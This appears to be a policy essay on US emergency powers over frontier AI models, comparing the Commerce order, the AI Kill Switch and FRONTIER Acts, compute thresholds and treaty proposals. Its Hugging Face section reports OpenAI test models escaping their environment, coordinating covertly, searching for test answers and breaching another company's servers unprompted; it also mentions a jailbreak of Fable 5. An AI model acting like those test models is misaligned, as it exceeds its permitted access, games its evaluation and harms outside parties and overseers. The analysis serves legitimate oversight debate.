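Axios quoted one person familiar with the June 12 order who called it "a de-facto licensing regime", meaning a formally voluntary process that developers cannot in practice refuse. Three organizations with quite different politics have made versions of this argument.

Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, which generally favors markets over regulation, gave the first warning on June 2, before the shutdown. His *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praised the executive order for not requiring "a federal permission slip". But he thought a review with secret benchmarks could "grow teeth later", and that future officials might use it to pressure developers over lawful content. He also feared that only the richest companies would be able to get through it. He was right that federal oversight could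 become coercive, but the government used export law rather than the review, and the first company hurt, Anthropic, was one of the richest.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the technology-minded right, objects in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. An applicant for an ordinary license can at least read the requirements, so on this argument the system was worse for developers than an open licensing law would have been.

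In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center-left Center for American Progress, Adam Conner worries most about who holds the power. He imagines officials secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats, or delaying a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that nobody would find out under secret rules.

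Conner also calls the export order a stark contradiction of the promise in Executive Order 14409. It contradicted the promise politically but not legally, because section 3(c) states only that section 3 itself does not authorize licensing, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump disclaimed licensing authority under section 3, Lutnick imposed licensing under a different authority. Article 22 of the Pandemic Agreement is similarly limited. It denies the WHO powers under that agreement but does not affect what governments do under their own laws.

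"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of how the most capable models were treated in the summer of 2026. One company lost its product the same evening it refused a request, and the next company agreed to a request and waited for clearance. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government, but that other models already on the market were below that level. The description therefore does not fit the AI industry as a whole.

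### The case for acting, and Amodei's proposal

The government's defenders start from what officials knew on the afternoon of June 12. A company with deep technical knowledge and money invested in Anthropic had told them that the safeguards on a powerful model had failed. If that was right, every hour of delay gave hostile governments and criminals time to use the model. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out this reading, in which a cautious official stops the export first and settles the technical questions afterwards. Uren does not admire the administration's methods, but he thinks Anthropic brought much of the trouble on itself by brushing off the concern. He advises the company to agree if officials ask it to reassess its safeguards.

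Later events strengthened the general argument. According to the senators, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. Even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily.

Stopping first and checking later is reasonable in an emergency, provided someone does check. In his letter, Lutnick set no deadline for confirming Amazon's finding and named nobody to do it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could have helped. It had about 30 staff and had already carried out more than 40 evaluations of AI models.

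Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block AI models. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared advanced models to aircraft and proposed that the government require testing and stop or reverse the release of models that fail. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance, an accusation Sacks had been making for some time. The table compares Amodei's proposal with the two actions the government took that month.

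| | Executive order, June 2 | Commerce letter, June 12 | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Nobody | Anthropic | Developers of all models above a set amount of computing power |
| Who assesses the danger | Federal agencies, with classified tests | Not stated | A qualified third party, public or private |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks | Not stated | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the others |
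| Duration | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Until further notice | Not stated |
| Protection against favoritism | None stated | None stated | Required, but not spelled out |

Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) says that the government had acted on one of Amodei's four dangers and taken its cue from a third party, and that his essay might weaken Anthropic's position if it went to court. This makes the order look more like Amodei's proposal than it was. The third party, Amazon, sells AI services and had no official role as an assessor, and the government did not publish a finding. Still, Amodei's safeguard, "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions," was the vaguest part of his list. The aim is right, but an official would need to know what those measures are. In July, members of Congress introduced two bills that tried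 to write some of them into law.

### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord at the White House on the safety of "Super Intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls it morally binding and says it leaves open the possibility of legislation. Open Magazine reported that the White House was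 considering turning it into binding regulation.

The accord addresses one of the summer's complaints because it applies the same terms to six companies instead of singling out one. Regular outside audits could also give officials better evidence to act on than a phone call from a rival. But the accord consists of voluntary promises by the companies, so it cannot take away the Commerce Department's power to send another letter. If the department sends one, developers still have no right to reasons, a deadline or an appeal.

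## Two bills that would give the US government a standing power to stop AI models

On July 23, 2026, members of the House introduced two bills that would give the US government a permanent power to stop an AI model. The Commerce Department had lifted its order against Anthropic three weeks earlier, and OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its models had broken into another company's computers. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

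### The attack on Hugging Face

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and ran them without direct internet access.

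The models got out through a service that fetched software packages from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Copies of the research model that were supposed to work separately also used the service to leave each other messages and share discoveries. Some searched for the answers to the test, and on July 10 one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, the next day the models exploited two unknown software flaws to run commands on its servers. By July 12 they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data.

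*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that Hugging Face shut the models out on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed it publicly on July 21. One OpenAI team had seen a model getting forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the security response in early July did not know how important that was.

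The attack drew attention to both bills but did not prompt them. The draft of the Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything about the attack, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Lieu and Moran cited both the attack and the June order, and complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

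### The bills compared

The table compares the introduced versions of two U.S. House of Representatives bills, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The homeland security secretary, through the department's cybersecurity agency, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | The commerce secretary, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
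| Trigger | An incident has occurred outside testing: interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage | A present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage |
| Firms covered | Firms that earned at least $500 million the year before from AI systems whose computing cost over $100 million | Any firm that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
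| What officials must write down | A report to Congress, with no deadline | The preliminary basis for a provisional order, full facts and reasons for a final order, and the conditions for lifting either |
| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, which the secretary can renew repeatedly on new findings |
| Appeal | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours, with silence after five days counting as refusal; federal appeals court within 60 days of the order | Department hearing and decision within 30 days of a request; court review only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
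| Disclosure | The company notifies users; officials need not publish the order | Officials notify Congress within 3 days and publish final orders with redactions |
| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for willful violations |

The Kill Switch Act would also require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, with fines of up to $2 million a day. This requirement is easy to defend, because an order to stop a model is useless if its developer can't carry it out. Orders would have to be proportionate and could range from suspending one account to a complete shutdown.

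But the Kill Switch Act has no rule for ending an order. The secretary only has to determine that an incident occurred, and that remains true after the company has fixed the fault. The 48-hour deadline for a petition would pass while the company's engineers were still working out what had gone wrong. The secretary could then refuse the petition by ignoring it, which would leave the company without an explanation to challenge. However, the company could go to court at once, because the bill doesn't require it to wait for the secretary's answer.

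The FRONTIER Act has a more careful procedure, in which the commerce secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too immediate for that, the secretary could act first but would have to explain why in writing. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, see the information behind the order, and make the department show that adequate evidence supported the order. To keep the restrictions, the secretary would then have to issue a final order with a full written finding. The developer could also apply to have an order lifted, and the secretary would have 14 days to answer.

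The weak point of the FRONTIER Act is its provisional order, which no court could review on ordinary legal grounds until a final order replaced it. The secretary, or an officer the secretary chooses, would run the hearing. An order as short as June's 18-day one could end before any judge considered whether the evidence supported it. An administration could therefore take a model offline, win concessions from the company and let the order lapse. The bill does bar a second provisional order on the same facts, so officials could not easily repeat this.

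### Would either bill have allowed the June order?

The Kill Switch Act would have been hard to apply to the problems behind the June order, although Lieu's office presented it as an answer to them. The homeland security secretary would have had to determine that a covered incident had already happened. Amazon's researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had died, and nobody had reported that the model resisted a shutdown or hid anything. Officials could have argued that the jailbreak was a loss of control because a model answering forbidden requests is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Anthropic could have replied that Amazon was testing the model, since the bill excludes "red-teaming" (deliberate attacks on a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses) and any "other structured testing".

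The revenue test is also ambiguous. A company must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means a single model, Fable 5 could not have qualified, because it was three days old, and the bill would miss nearly every new model in its first year. If it means all of a company's large models, Anthropic would qualify. The second reading makes more sense, and the department could adjust the definitions by rule, but the meaning should be settled before an emergency.

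The FRONTIER Act would probably have allowed a provisional order that Friday. The commerce secretary would have needed only a preliminary determination that Fable 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which can include help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available. Officials could have argued that the jailbreak would give criminals the abilities of Mythos 5, and that a single cyberattack can do more than $1 billion in damage. The NotPetya malware of 2017 cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate, but much of that was lost business, which the bill may not count as property damage.

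Anthropic had a good factual defense, because it reported that the flaws were minor and already known. The bill excludes risks from information that people can get in a similar form from sources other than general-purpose AI models. Under this exclusion, Anthropic would have been helped more by the flaws being known than by its finding that rival models could also detect them. That finding would still have been evidence that Fable 5 added little to the danger. On the public evidence, I doubt the government could have justified a final order.

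The FRONTIER Act would have changed the procedure more than it would have changed the first evening's result. Lutnick would have had to tell Anthropic what the risk was, what would end the order, and any fix that would help. Congress would have received a copy within three days. Lutnick would have needed a full written finding to continue the restrictions beyond July 27.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials couldn't use export law for that purpose. But the rule applies only if catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. Lutnick's letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses, and a future secretary could cite the same regulation. A court would then have to determine the official's real reason,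 and that kind of question remained unanswered after June's events.

### Would either bill have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

The behavior of OpenAI's models closely fits the Kill Switch Act's description of a loss of control. They pursued a goal nobody had given them and got around the restrictions on their environment. But they did this during a test, which would have given OpenAI a strong defense. The government could argue that the test was not red-teaming, because the bill's definition requires a controlled environment and the test stopped being controlled once the models reached Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could still argue that it was "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

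It is also unclear whether the bill covers a model that only its developer uses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) interprets it as covering systems offered to third parties, which would leave out the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, played a smaller part in the attack. The exclusion for testing has a sensible purpose, because companies should not fear a shutdown order for finding dangerous behavior in the laboratory. But it should end when a test harms someone outside the laboratory.

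The FRONTIER Act avoids both problems. It covers internal use, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI has described the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The government would still have had to show a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in property damage. Because the known damage was far smaller, officials would have had to base their case on what the models could have done next with their access to Hugging Face's systems, which many other developers rely on. That case is plausible but would need technical evidence.

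Timing was a bigger obstacle than either bill's wording. An order would have been most useful between July 11 and July 13, when nobody had yet connected the attack to OpenAI's models. By the time OpenAI made the connection, Hugging Face had shut the models out and OpenAI had started stopping its tests. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the research model, according to its July 28 update (OpenAI, 2026). An order at that point could have kept the model off, but the commerce secretary would have struggled to show that the model still posed an imminent danger.

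Reporting rules might have helped earlier. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a loss of control once they had good reason to believe it had occurred. If the unauthorized internet access in late May counted, officials could have heard about it six weeks before the attack. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI might have treated the episode as an ordinary security fault. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and excludes testing from that duty too.

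### Supporters, critics and progress in Congress

Several AI safety groups support the Kill Switch Act, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the bill would close a "gap" because no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. As the office describes it, the poll was about whether developers should have a switch, and voters who support that may not want the homeland security secretary to control it.

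*Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (Charles, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall one day after the bill, raised the charge of a power grab and warned in its headline that the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim". That overstates the power, since a covered incident must have occurred and a court can review the order. But a secretary would find the accusation hard to refute if they didn't have to publish reasons or set an end date.

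The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of them, Erin Houchin of Indiana, said OpenAI's escape was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Another, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called the bill "not perfect" but necessary.

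Much of the dispute over Obernolte and Trahan's proposals has been about state laws, not emergency orders. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers regarding catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Lieu also says he would reject federal standards that act as a ceiling. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws offering more protection than the federal one, but she had not released a new text by the end of the month.

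Neither bill was close to becoming law at that point. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu was pressing Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not become law by the end of the session must be reintroduced in the new Congress. Lieu will then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18 and will hold the majority.

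### The Senate bill, the EU and the UK

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require AI models to be checked before release. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy, and those who deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't set a score that a model must reach, so it falls short of full licensing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, whereas neither House bill has a sunset clause for its emergency power.

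The European Union already has a power to stop models. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can hold talks with the developer before making the request. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that ignores a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fines. The procedure is better suited to withdrawing a dangerous product than to stopping an attack in progress. The act mainly covers models on the EU market, so it would probably not have applied to OpenAI's research model during testing.

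The UK has no comparable law for AI models. Its government said in July 2024 that it would seek to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but did not propose a power to shut one down. In November 2025 it introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let ministers give directions to important digital businesses, including large data centers, when a threat to their systems endangers national security. In a severe emergency, ministers might also use the Civil Contingencies Act, which they avoided during the pandemic.

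### Constitutional challenges

American developers could challenge rules like these in court on several grounds, and their strongest objections would be to rules that require approval before release. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein used this principle to challenge export licensing for encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, holding that source code was speech, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

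Courts have not settled whether that protection extends to a model's weights or answers. People write source code partly to explain ideas to other people, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The government would argue that it was regulating a dangerous capability, not an opinion. It could also cite the Supreme Court's unanimous decision of January 2025 on a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court upheld that law partly because it was aimed at national security and not at what users said.

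If courts treated releasing a model as speech, the bills' procedures would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must bear the burden of proof and that a court must decide quickly. The Kill Switch Act's rule that silence means refusal and the FRONTIER Act's delay before ordinary court review would both look weak by that standard, although developers could still bring constitutional claims during the FRONTIER Act's delay.

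Developers could also argue that an order takes their property without due process. The Supreme Court has long let officials act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In 1908 it upheld Chicago's power to seize and destroy spoiled food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. The FRONTIER Act fits this tradition fairly well, since it requires a hearing within weeks. The Kill Switch Act provides no hearing on the shutdown order itself, only the petition and the appeals court.

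Fines are another weak point in the Kill Switch Act, because the homeland security secretary could impose them without going to court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks to fine someone for fraud, that person has a right to a jury trial. The government could answer that AI safety duties are new and unlike fraud, which courts have tried for centuries. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this dispute by requiring the attorney general to sue to collect fines.

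Both bills would largely remove one objection to the June order, that Congress never clearly authorized it. The FRONTIER Act could raise a different objection, because a president might claim that he has a constitutional power to protect the country and that Congress cannot confine it to a single procedure. That claim would run against the main precedent, a 1952 Supreme Court ruling that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

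## Controls on computing power, from reporting rules to treaty proposals

The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations first appeared in an American rule in 2023. The threshold is an amount of compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. A control on compute can apply to a developer before anyone knows what a model will be able to do, months earlier than an order like the one of June 2026, which stops a model that already exists.

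Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why regulators find compute attractive. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, so sellers can refuse to deliver them and officials can count them, along with the operations they perform. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs thousands of chips in a data center that draws a lot of electricity. Very few firms can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

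Governments could use compute to see who is building what, to steer resources towards useful projects, or to enforce a ban. These uses would give them very different amounts of power, and the 2023 reporting rule involved only the first.

### What a threshold does and how it ages

A compute threshold classifies models before anyone has tested them. As a rough rule, training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes 6 × 500 billion × 33 trillion operations, or about 10²⁶. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so training would take 30,000 of them about three months. Developers can calculate this in advance, so nobody would cross a threshold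 at that level by accident, and hobbyists don't have the hardware to reach it.

But the threshold is only a proxy for danger, and better algorithms make it a less accurate one. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because McCandlish said only "most".

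McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation, but OpenAI's description of its research model had suggested the opposite. Outsiders can't settle the point because developers usually keep their computing figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't have its rivals' data. A regulator without those figures would not know which models its law covered.

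Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. McCandlish wants regulators to also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Each time regulators lower the threshold, they bring capable models back under the rules but also cover more firms.

### The 2023 reporting rule

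Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. At the time, no publicly known model had passed that threshold. The reports had to describe the training, how the company protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too, but the order did not require anyone to get permission.

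Biden relied for authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry during the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies. The Commerce Department had mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defense, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. Unlike those surveys, which recorded an industry's condition at one moment, the new reports would continue indefinitely. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush warned that using Section 705 to survey companies in peacetime would intrude on their owners and workers.

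Republican officials, libertarian commentators and industry lobbyists accused Biden of overreach. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argues that Congress meant the act for producing and stockpiling tangible goods, and that Biden used it against a speculative future threat. She applies the same standard to President Trump, criticizing his use of the act to keep meat-processing plants open in 2020. The Institute for Law & AI's memo calls several of the legal objections dubious, including the claim that the act covers production and not restriction. That claim is weak, since a duty to report restricts very little. Mehra's argument about purpose is harder to dismiss, because section 705 ties the demand for information to administering the act or studying industry, while the order's aims included reducing discrimination and disinformation.

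No court decided the question. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican Party had promised this in its platform, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". In a new order three days later, Trump described Biden's policies as barriers to American leadership in AI. These were objections to the policy, so the repeal did not settle the legal question. It also ended the government's only mandatory source of information about large training runs, 17 months before officials had to judge Fable 5 in a single afternoon.

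### The Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced a much more ambitious control, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and about 20 other countries under arms embargoes could get none. Everyone else, roughly 120 countries, faced a national limit of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. The rule also required a license to export the weights of the most capable models, again those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them.

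Officials wanted to stop Chinese firms from getting chips through third countries and to keep the largest training runs in the United States and allied countries. Nvidia complained that officials had drafted the 200-plus-page rule in secret and without proper legislative review. Nvidia had sales to lose, but its complaint about procedure was fair. The department asked for comments only after publishing the rule, though nobody had to comply for 120 days. Foreign governments objected to how the rule ranked their countries. It put Poland, Portugal and 15 other EU members in the middle group, and Germany and France in the top one.

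The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It then negotiated large chip sales country by country, starting with the Gulf states. Separate deals leave officials more discretion than published limits, which buyers can at least read even if they dislike them.

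### SB 1047 and the charge of serving incumbents

California's legislature tried to regulate the same class of models. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care that it did not cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage. An early version would also have created a state agency to oversee them, but legislators removed that provision in August.

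Opponents, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that the bill would entrench the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors, and hurt startups and developers who publish their models' weights. Yet OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and Anthropic said only that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The large companies' opposition doesn't fully rebut the charge, because a large company can dislike a rule that would hurt its smaller rivals even more. The $100 million floor is a stronger rebuttal, since a startup that can spend that much on one training run can also afford a safety plan. The floor gave less protection to people who build on published weights, because developers might have stopped publishing them for fear of lawsuits.

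Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill judged models only by cost and size, and that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. McCandlish's disclosure supports part of this objection. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a law on safety plans and incident reports. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and put its heaviest duties on firms with more than $500 million in revenue.

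The charge returned in a different form in 2026, when the leading companies themselves began asking for limits. In September, Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and mentioned that his company's advocacy of regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture. Karpf accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial racing makes AI's risks worse and that regulation can change this. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race, and asks whether the industry should police itself. The leading company does gain if everyone slows down. But Anthropic expects a threshold of 10²⁵ to affect it more than most developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The proposed threshold is therefore less convenient for Anthropic than 10²⁶ would be, though this doesn't answer Karpf's question about who should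 choose the number.

### Treaties drafted before the crisis

National rules can't stop a developer from moving its training abroad, so some researchers want an international agreement. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will reach such an agreement in normal times. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to bind them by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Wilkinson and colleagues expect serious rules only after a disaster, just as Chernobyl led to international norms on nuclear safety.

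Chatham House advises governments to draft an AI agreement now and keep it ready for a crisis. The model is a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American officials had drafted a plan to phase out a group of refrigerants years before other governments were ready to agree, so the final negotiations went faster. Chatham House suggests fixing an AI agreement's scope and main duties in advance, writing the rest as modules that can be adapted to the crisis, and agreeing on "red lines" that would trigger particular responses. It also suggests that governments prepare domestic emergency powers with defined triggers, judicial limits and strict transparency.

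Writing the draft in advance would avoid the haste behind laws like the Patriot Act. But critics cite drafts that predate a crisis as evidence that officials wanted the power all along. Drafters could weaken that accusation by publishing the text before any crisis occurs. A secret draft may be more likely, though, because diplomats prefer informal talks and the paper itself praises discussions away from official positions.

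The paper also proposes postponing decisions on enforcement, sovereignty and burden-sharing until governments approve the agreement and bring it into force. Governments similarly postponed the Pandemic Agreement's annex, and that treaty still can't open for signature. A compute treaty with the same gap might be ready when a disaster happens but not yet be binding on anyone.

### Treaties to cap or halt training

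Some proposals call for restrictions before a disaster happens. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading developer agreed to the pause.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American threshold, and monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost roughly half a million dollars, and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. The treaty would also forbid research that makes training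 more efficient, because it would let people build dangerous models below the cap.

That last provision is severe, but the draft needs it. Another scheme, known on LessWrong as Plan A, would instead require developers to publish their algorithmic advances, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN argues that McCandlish's figures weaken this theory because they suggest that smaller, unwatched clusters may soon be dangerous too. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long. The strength of these objections depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If those abilities appear only in models the size of Fable 5 or larger, inspectors would still have large clusters to look for.

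### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply

Because compute thresholds become outdated, OpenAI has suggested measuring the model instead. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as someone guessing a coin toss. Developers would agree not to go below a given perplexity until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring what their models do. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's forecast that further transformative abilities will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. In natural logarithms, the usual unit, that is a perplexity of about 2.

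OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a policy in a post on November 30. They argued that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability should loosen as safety methods improve, and that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

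A clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it registers gains from better algorithms. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it for that reason. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw three drawbacks in perplexity.

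His main objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practices tasks and gets rewards. The scores below come from Anthropic's own index of general capability, as reported by 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

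| Models | Pretraining result | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | GPT-4.5 better | 137 and 149 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same | 130, 133 and 140 |

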